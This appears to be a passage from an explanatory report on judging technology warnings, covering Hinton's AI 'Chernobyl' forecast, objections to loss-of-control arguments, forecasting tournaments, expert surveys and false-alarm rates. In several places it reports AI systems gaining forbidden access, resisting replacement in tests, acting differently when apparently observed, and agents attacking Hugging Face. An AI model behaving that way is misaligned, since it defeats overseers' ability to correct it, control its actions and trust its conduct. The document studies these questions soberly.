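Hinton made a checkable forecast in November. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates the interview to 3 November. The Hungarian news site 444 reports that he used "Chernobyl" to mean a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week.

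Hinton compared the attack on Hugging Face with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. That accident had no victims, according to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, but Chernobyl followed seven years later. Hinton allows at most 17 months between the attack and an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

The forecast will be wrong if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027. A middling event, such as a blackout in one country, would be hard to judge because it would be far smaller than the one 444 describes, and investigators may take months to establish whether AI caused it. Khaama Press calls the possible cause an "AI-enabled" attack, which would include one by a criminal gang using AI as a tool. Such an attack would be a misuse of AI and could make Hinton's forecast correct, but it would not be evidence that people had lost control of AI.

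He knows how neural networks learn, but the forecast also depends on how power grids and banks withstand attacks, and he has no special knowledge of that. His forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way, because he knew the software much better than the hospitals.

Carlsmith writes in his report that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. The AI systems he worries about would actively work against the people who tried to stop them, which limits the comparison with nuclear accidents. Hinton says the world could recover from his "Chernobyl", so it would be like a nuclear accident rather than the loss of control Carlsmith describes. He even hopes it might do some good by making world leaders act.

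### Objections and replies

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and breed, they said, whereas AI has no such history and will not develop it unless somebody builds it in. This is a good answer to films about robot rebellions, but it doesn't address the argument that a system with no drive to dominate could still resist shutdown as a means to its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. His argument applies only to a system that reasons about its own shutdown and puts fetching the coffee above obeying, and developers may be able to prevent both.

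Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object on more practical grounds that companies give software more authority only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They argue that a system so literal-minded that it would wreck the world to carry out an instruction would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. Most crude errors probably would show up early in this way. The argument is less reassuring for a system that behaves well because it is being observed, and the difference between Claude Opus 4's conduct in apparent tests and in apparently real situations suggests that this problem is real. Competition may also lead a company to hand over authority before it has finished checking the system.

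Carlsmith also stresses that an AI system that seeks power would still find it hard to gain. A rogue system would need computing power, money and secrecy, and its opponents would have AI of their own. He expects earlier and smaller failures to prompt recalls, laws and international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power. Paul Ehrlich underestimated this kind of adaptation when he forecast famine. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it might fail with AI: the technology may improve too fast for people to learn from each failure, careful companies may lose business to careless ones, and some systems may behave well until they could resist human control successfully.

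One objection to the argument for loss of control is that no evidence could count against it. If an AI system misbehaves, proponents count that as evidence, and if it behaves well, they can say it is hiding its goals. Proponents should therefore say what would change their minds. One reasonable answer is a long record of capable agents accepting shutdown and not using forbidden access that would help them, when they show no sign of suspecting a test. A better answer would be a method for reading a network's goals directly, once researchers had checked it on models in which they had planted hidden goals.

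As further evidence for the argument, Armstrong and his colleagues note that critics have often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and that the argument's defenders have found a flaw each time. This is a reason to distrust quick solutions but little more, because it concerns the critics who spoke up at conferences and not the best objections anyone could make.

None of these replies shows that today's systems could take control of humanity, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot, according to International Business Times. The most worried experts have later systems in mind, especially ones that AI has helped to design.

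### Scoring the argument and Hinton's warnings

Omohundro and Bostrom made the structural argument without dates, so Hinton's warnings of 2026 get separate marks.

| Part | Omohundro and Bostrom | Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly right: AI agents make plans and carry them out, but superintelligence has not arrived | Open: he says AI may soon be smarter than people |
| Date | None | Open: his "Chernobyl" is due by the end of 2027 and his decade ends in 2036 |
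| Mechanism | Partly right: some systems gained forbidden access or resisted replacement in tests, but nobody has shown that most would | Open: no AI system has attacked a power grid or the payment system on its own |
| Consequence | Open | Open |
| Remedy | Open: nobody knows how to guarantee a system's goals | Open: no independent authority has yet approved models in the way he proposes |

Hinton proposes an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Before releasing a new model, a company would have to give this authority good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. Clubic reports that he also backs a plan by Finland and 32 other countries for compulsory tests supervised by independent evaluators.

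Both proposals apply best to dangers that appear after release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an authority that examined only finished products would have examined them too late. Hinton told *Newsnight* that people have to work out how to design AI so that it won't want to get rid of them. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports his view that people are putting nowhere near enough effort into this. In 2023, he could see no path that guaranteed safety (Fortune, 2023). He now thinks that people are still in control and might stay in control if they try hard enough.

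## What larger samples of forecasts and warnings show

The warnings described so far are all famous, so they cannot show how often forecasts and warnings come true. Several researchers have collected many claims by some rule and scored every one, but their results depend strongly on how they chose the claims.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, searched online for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues converted each of these dates to a single year and compared them.

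Experts' dates were spread about as widely as non-experts'. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100. Later predictions did not agree with one another any more closely than earlier ones.

More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. If forecasters had been converging on a particular date, the predicted wait should have shrunk over time. Someone who expected AI in 2030 would have said 70 years in 1960 and 30 years in 2000. A wait that stays near 20 years suggests the number depends on something other than the state of the technology. Perhaps 20 years is soon enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster accountable.

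The sample includes only people who cared enough about AI to publish a date. An equal spread of dates also does not prove equal accuracy, because nobody can yet measure how far off most of them were. The sample ends in 2012, before deep learning took over the field, and today's forecasters can extend measured trends that did not exist then. The 95 dates are therefore good evidence against trusting an expert's unsupported judgement about when AI will arrive, but weaker evidence against a forecast based on data.

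Two of the best-known early predictions fit the finding about experts, since the one from people with stronger credentials was less accurate. In 1955 four leading researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time, yet the tasks took decades. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly explained why language and context would be so hard for machines, although he pushed his conclusions too far.

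### Why scores for futurists differ so much

Forecasts are more accurate in some fields than in others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were. Albright attributes the higher rate to steady trends in the cost and power of electronics, which were already under way in 1967 and which Kahn and Wiener could extend.

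If Kahn and Wiener meant a chance of at least 80% by "very likely", they were badly overconfident in the list as a whole but about right in its computing forecasts. They gave no percentages, though, so nobody can check this properly. Their descriptions are also broad, so judges have to decide with hindsight what counts as an innovation's arrival.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how much depends on the judge. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments:

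- 27% true
- 15% weakly true
- 14% weakly false
- 32% false
- 11% impossible to classify.

The 42% usually cited as Kurzweil's success rate is the share of assessments, not of statements, that were favorable. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the assessments. A second, less careful exercise found 57% of the statements false or weakly false.

Kurzweil scored his own predictions at 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147, or 86%, in another. The 127 include 12 predictions rated "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Dan Luu, a technology blogger, scored a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7%. An article had cited that list to support the 86% figure.

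The scores of 42%, 86% and 7% contradict one another less than they seem to, because they are based on different lists and standards. None of them comes with a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 42% is better than a well-informed person without Kurzweil's theories would have scored on the same statements. Armstrong and colleagues find the 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific, such as one that volunteers' idle computers would be linked over the internet into virtual supercomputers. They are less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes.

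Luu wanted to compare forecasting methods. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the sample himself. All of those he examined did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, and several others made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. Luu then added forecasters he remembered as good, so that he would have some successes for comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

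Luu admits that this second group is a biased sample. He chose its members because they had succeeded, so their success can't show that their methods work. Caplan's perfect score also came mostly from betting against other people's wild claims, which is easier than making a bold claim that comes true.

Luu's account of how the futurists failed is more useful, because it rests on their reasoning. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year. The average person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking with age. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted. Luu concludes that poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to everything and seldom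 examined their errors, which is close to what Philip Tetlock found about the forecasters he called hedgehogs.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, gives the impression that futurists have been much better at predicting what will be technically possible than when it will happen or how it will affect society. The post doesn't score the forecasts, and one reader warned that an unsystematic choice of examples could create the same impression. Airships, another reader's example, illustrate the pattern well. For two centuries, writers correctly predicted airships but also expected them to capture cities and sink navies.

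### The tournament of 2022

A tournament avoids some of these problems because its organisers write the questions in advance and everyone answers the same ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on many short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts to argue and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

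By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
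| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But all four results came from better language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is probably between these two, and closer to the lower one.

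Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier series of contests, but there AI experts did worse than trained forecasters instead of better. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests. They expected the best program to reach about 13% on MATH a year later, and it reached 50%. They also underestimated the score on MMLU, but slightly overestimated the score on a test of whether image software resists deliberately altered pictures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it even more.

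The tournament's climate results suggest that the experts looked better on AI because they expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. They expected more change in climate technology too, but there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

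Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events. Suppose a tournament asks about ten events that each have a 5% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case, someone who answered 0% every time would score better than someone who answered 5%, although the second person knew the true odds. A rule that always predicts no change is also useless as a source of warnings. Trend extrapolation is harder to dismiss. An expert who expects a sharp break in a trend should be able to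 say what will cause it.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Averaging works well because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it cannot remove a mistake that most people share, such as expecting slow progress in AI.

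### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not converge, though its organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring them together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups should have reached good estimates by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Fatigue may have contributed to the lack of agreement, because the two sides met only after they had spent months on the questions.

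To see whether forecasting records could help settle the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on short-term questions that now have answers with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate.

Superforecasters' good records do not show that their low estimates of AI risk are right, nor do the experts' better forecasts on AI tests show that their higher estimates are, though both arguments are popular. The tests measure what AI can do, but the risk also depends on what AI systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

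But accuracy may still be related to long-term judgement despite the near-zero correlation. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which lowers the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. The correlation may also be low because few of the questions had much to do with extinction and the participants were fairly similar in accuracy. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

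### What surveys and panels expect from AI

The wording of a question can greatly affect AI researchers' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Some forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The two questions sound almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060 for tasks, so that forecast moved 13 years earlier in one year.

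Metaculus, which combines many volunteers' forecasts, has moved even more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its median date for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. In February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before, and in late July the site showed October 2032. A forecaster who expects an estimate to keep moving earlier should make the whole change at once. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters were slow to respond to the evidence, though the small recent reversals are what one would expect from a forecast that has caught up.

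The most systematic source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. Most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from disagreement between experts. If each expert's range of dates has a standard deviation of ten years, the range for the whole panel has one of about 14 years. A single expert's range will therefore be too narrow, even if that expert is honest about being unsure.

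The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the dates for AGI that the panel gave in April and May. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard.

| Who | What they were dating | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
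| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two rows assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for that was 80%, so the experts' figures imply a chance of only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% that it happens by 2050. The *AI 2027* team expects much faster progress, with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But the panel answered several months before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that, judging by recent test results, the median expert is substantially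 underestimating progress.

Critics have also found problems with how the panel works. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, leaving sceptics without an answer that fitted their views. The question also asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario. An answer of 30% for rapid progress could mean a 30% chance that every panelist will choose it, or certainty that 30% of them will. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had misinterpreted the answers.

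According to the institute's February 2026 summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on its ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that the full report gives a very different account. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the prospect of AI replacing them, but its advice to read beyond the summary is sound.

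### Scoring a model apart from its inputs

A structural argument often comes with a numerical model, which can give a wrong answer because its inputs were wrong. Climate scientists have worked out a fair way to deal with this. A climate model contains a theory of how much the earth warms when greenhouse gases trap more heat. To forecast the temperature in a given year, it also needs an estimate of future emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics, and physicists have no special insight into those.

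The two parts can be scored separately. Scientists measure the additional heat in watts per square metre of the earth's surface. Suppose a model made in 1990 assumed that this heat would rise by 1.8 watts over 30 years and forecast 0.9°C of warming, but the heat rose by 1.2 watts and the earth warmed by 0.6°C. Although the forecast was 50% too high, the model predicted 0.5°C of warming per watt (0.9 ÷ 1.8), and the actual figure was also 0.5°C (0.6 ÷ 1.2), so the physics was right.

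The correction can also count against a model. If another model had assumed the same 1.8 watts and forecast 0.6°C, it would have got the temperature right by luck. Its figure of 0.33°C per watt would have been a third too low, and its next forecast would probably be wrong.

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues applied this method to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). Ten agreed with the warming that followed, and 14 agreed when the researchers compared warming per unit of additional heat. The best-known example is James Hansen's 1988 forecast. Its middle scenario showed about 50% too much warming, mainly because it assumed higher levels of methane and CFCs than actually occurred. Part of the error arose because the Montreal Protocol succeeded in limiting CFCs.

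The score of 14 out of 17 should be read with some caution. "Agreed" means the difference was within the margin of error, which is easier to achieve over short periods, when natural variation is large. Many of the models share ideas and code, so they are not 17 independent tests. A government planning sea walls needed to know the actual temperature, so the relevant score for that purpose is the uncorrected ten out of 17.

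Used loosely, the method would excuse any failed forecast, because a forecaster can always blame the inputs. It is fair only if the forecaster stated the input in advance, other people can measure it, and the theory being tested was not supposed to predict it. The 1970s estimates of ozone loss pass this test because they were based on a stated level of CFC use, which governments then cut. The method does not excuse Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast. India's population, his main input, grew roughly as he expected, but the famines did not come, so the error was in his theory. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists had no stated input to correct.

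For AI, the nearest equivalent of emissions is computing power. A forecast of how much a given increase in computing power should improve AI can still be tested if a chip shortage or a new law slows the increase, unlike a forecast that gives only a date.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All of these studies score forecasts, but few researchers have tried to count how many warnings were false alarms. The most thorough attempt is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government had regulated a minor or nonexistent risk. They then checked each claim against reviews by scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization.

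A case counted as genuine only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected danger was absent. The 88 cases divide as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
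| Critics had considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other genuine false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Saccharin carried an American cancer warning because it causes tumours in rats, but by a process that doesn't seem to matter in people. American regulators were slow to approve food irradiation. The US government expected the maize disease to ruin another harvest in 1971 and had farmers plant more maize, but the harvest survived, probably because of the weather. The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which one book still dismissed in 1994.

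The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can kill people. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base, killing one. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million people would have about 200 to 400 cases with the vaccine and fewer than 40 without it. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew and the millions of deaths they feared. They note, however, that nobody properly discussed a proposal to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

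Four genuine cases out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Their figures do show that critics often call a warning false when the evidence doesn't support them. They don't show how often warnings are false, because the result depends heavily on which cases count:

- Leaving out everything except the cases with a clear verdict on the risk gives 4 false alarms against 28 real risks, or 12.5%.
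- If all 32 uncertain cases eventually proved harmless, false alarms would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56%.
- If all 32 proved dangerous, they would fall to 4 out of 64, or 6%.

The rule that a regulator must have acted also excludes some of the clearest false alarms. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the scare led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. The rule excludes this scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That suits a study of regulation, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning also needs to count the false alarms that regulators rightly ignored.

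The list is not a fair sample either. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Such writers tend to choose subjects that people are still arguing about, so forgotten alarms are unlikely to appear. The list omits the recombinant DNA scare, although the National Institutes of Health imposed strict rules because of it. It also omits Ehrlich's warnings of famine and Wiener's of unemployment, which fall outside environmental and health regulation.

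The comparison with missed warnings is weaker still. The agency's first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of harms that governments had been too slow to prevent. Its editors asked industry representatives to suggest false alarms and received no suitable examples. But the agency chose its cases on the advice of editors and an advisory board, and assigned them to authors who had already worked on them. Although cases chosen this way can show that delay is often harmful, they cannot establish that governments act too late more often than they act on false alarms.

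A real base rate for warnings would require a list compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could go through ten years of a scientific journal, record every warning of serious harm, and check each one decades later. They would still have to separate false alarms from harms that precautions had averted. For recombinant DNA, that took experiments and years of relaxed rules.

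## What the cases have in common, and how to weigh a new warning

This table collects the marks from the eight cases. Three of the cases contain two warnings each, so there are eleven rows.

| Warning | Capability | Date | Mechanism | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr and the Franck Report on the atomic bomb | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Open | Open |
| Ehrlich on famine | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
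| *The Limits to Growth* | Right | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Berg and colleagues on recombinant DNA | Right | None | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Molina and Rowland on CFCs | Right | Open | Partly right | Right | Right |
| Wiener on automatic factories | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Open |
| Hinton on radiologists | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | Partly right | Open | Open | Open | None |
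| Racing between AI developers | Open | None | Partly right | Open | Open |
| Omohundro and Bostrom on loss of control | Partly right | None | Partly right | Open | Open |
| Hinton on loss of control | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The warners mostly understood what their technologies could do. Of the nine settled capability marks, eight are "right" or "partly right". But no warning was fully right about the date or the mechanism, and only the CFC warning was right about the consequence. These counts are not a base rate, and the AI warnings are mostly still unsettled. Still, the same few mistakes recur, and a reader can look for them in a new warning.

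### Why dates, mechanisms and structural arguments fail

Dated forecasts fail when they depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, or when people adopt the technology faster or slower than expected. The Franck committee's forecast of three or four years held up well because the Americans were about to show that a bomb was possible, which left other countries with mainly engineering problems. The factories Wiener forecast needed machines that could recognise and handle objects, and nobody knew how to build those. The software in Hinton's forecast passed narrow tests almost at once, but hospitals, insurers and regulators did not hand the work over to it. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong because Indian farmers adopted new varieties of wheat faster than he expected.

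A reader can therefore ask what still has to happen before the forecast date. If a technology has a 70% chance of being ready within ten years, and buyers then have a 50% chance of adopting it before the ten years are up, the chance of both is only 35%. An expert who knows only the technology may give 70% as the chance of the whole forecast.

The mechanisms described in warnings fail because of processes the warner did not know about. Chemists had not thought of reactions on cloud particles, and Berg and his colleagues did not know how poorly a laboratory strain of *E. coli* would spread a virus. Ehrlich knew how populations grow but not how wars and markets cause famines. Warners often know one part of a causal chain well and guess the rest, so it helps to ask who has tested each step.

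Structural arguments fail when they leave out how people would respond. Ehrlich left out the responses of farmers and parents, and Wiener gave too little weight to governments that could cut taxes and customers who would buy new things. Franck and colleagues may have underrated deterrence. The strongest form of the argument about AI developers left out the possibility that a company would stop after its own accident.

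### Where the cases disagree

The structural arguments in these cases were not consistently more reliable than the dates, so a missed date is no evidence that the argument behind it is sound. Ehrlich and Wiener were wrong about both. The physicists' estimate of when the American monopoly would end has held up better than their claim that an arms race would probably end in war.

The arguments that held differ from those that failed partly in whether self-interest made the problem worse. Each state that built a bomb to protect itself intensified the arms race, whereas mine owners and farmers made money by relieving shortages. A structural argument therefore seems stronger if self-interest worsens the problem it describes. By this standard, the argument about racing between AI developers is closer to the one about the arms race than to the famine forecast. But the rule comes from a few cases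 whose results were already known, so it needs testing on others.

Gaps in warners' knowledge also led to errors in both directions. Ozone loss was worse than predicted because of chemistry the warners didn't know about, while recombinant DNA looked more dangerous than it was because they didn't know enough about *E. coli*. Knowing more did not always help, as Groves's estimates of the Soviet bomb showed.

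### Evidence for a reader who is not an expert

Most people who have to judge a warning can't check the science. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) disagrees in *Experts*, arguing that a layperson can have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's, even without understanding them. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side presents, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past track records.

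The arguments behind a warning are most useful for judging structural claims, while the experts' credentials and track records are most useful for judging forecasts. Agreement among experts and the interests they hold matter for both.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if laypeople can check it too. Structural arguments tend to contain more exoteric statements than forecasts do. In the invented example of the virologist, anyone can look up whether a law obliges DNA sellers to screen their orders, but few people can judge whether a small laboratory will be able to build a virus in ten years. In the argument about AI developers, laypeople can likewise check whether a company loses business by waiting, although whether training gives a model unintended goals is a technical question.

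A layperson who can't judge the experts' statements can still follow how they answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. In the dispute over CFCs, for example, manufacturers suggested that soil or the sea might absorb the gases, and scientists answered with measurements. Goldman warns that quick, fluent answers are weak evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A written exchange is therefore usually better evidence than a televised debate. An answer is also weak evidence if nobody could test it, such as the reply that a well-behaved AI system must be hiding its goals.

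### What agreement among experts adds

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true warnings and 40% of false ones. One endorsement doubles the odds that a warning is true. Endorsements from three such experts who reached their views independently multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if two of them always repeat what the first one says, the three endorsements together only double the odds.

Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if the second follows the first only 40% of the time. But a second expert who has studied the first's reasons can still add evidence. If the second accepts 90% of the first's true conclusions and only 60% of the false ones, their agreement multiplies the odds that a conclusion is true by another 1.5. A small group of independent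 critics can therefore outweigh a large group of followers.

AI experts seem to disagree in blocs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of beliefs:

- Some see AI as a controllable tool. They expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think that people can always switch them off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated.
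- Others see it as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

If beliefs cluster like this, ten experts from the same cluster do not provide ten independent assessments. The clusters do overlap, however. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

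Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that very different goals call for the same means. Only 15% of those who knew the research on supervising highly capable AI believed that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest.

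There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the other way round. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short text to read, although five minutes of reading is a weak test. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

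Readers learn more from finding what the two clusters of experts disagree about than from counting the experts in each. Much of the dispute is about whether future AI systems will have goals of their own, and experiments and incidents provide direct evidence on that question.

### What credentials cover

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with a student's knowledge and methods. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, however, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices. This seems too strong as a general claim about forecasts, because members of the public did far worse than experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

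An expert's credentials add weight only to the parts of a warning that fall within their expertise. The safety researchers in Field's survey, for example, knew the arguments about loss of control better than other respondents, but knew slightly less about some technical parts of machine learning.

### Do AI companies warn in order to advertise?

If one of two experts has a reason to mislead and the other doesn't, a layperson should trust the second more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since an interest can also shape what someone sincerely believes.

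Critics of AI companies make a similar charge, that the companies' warnings may work as advertisements because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Businesses have used fear to sell things before. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his rivals' alternating current as deadly. Unlike the AI companies, he was warning about someone else's product. But high-voltage wires did kill people, so a warning can serve its author's interests and still be partly true.

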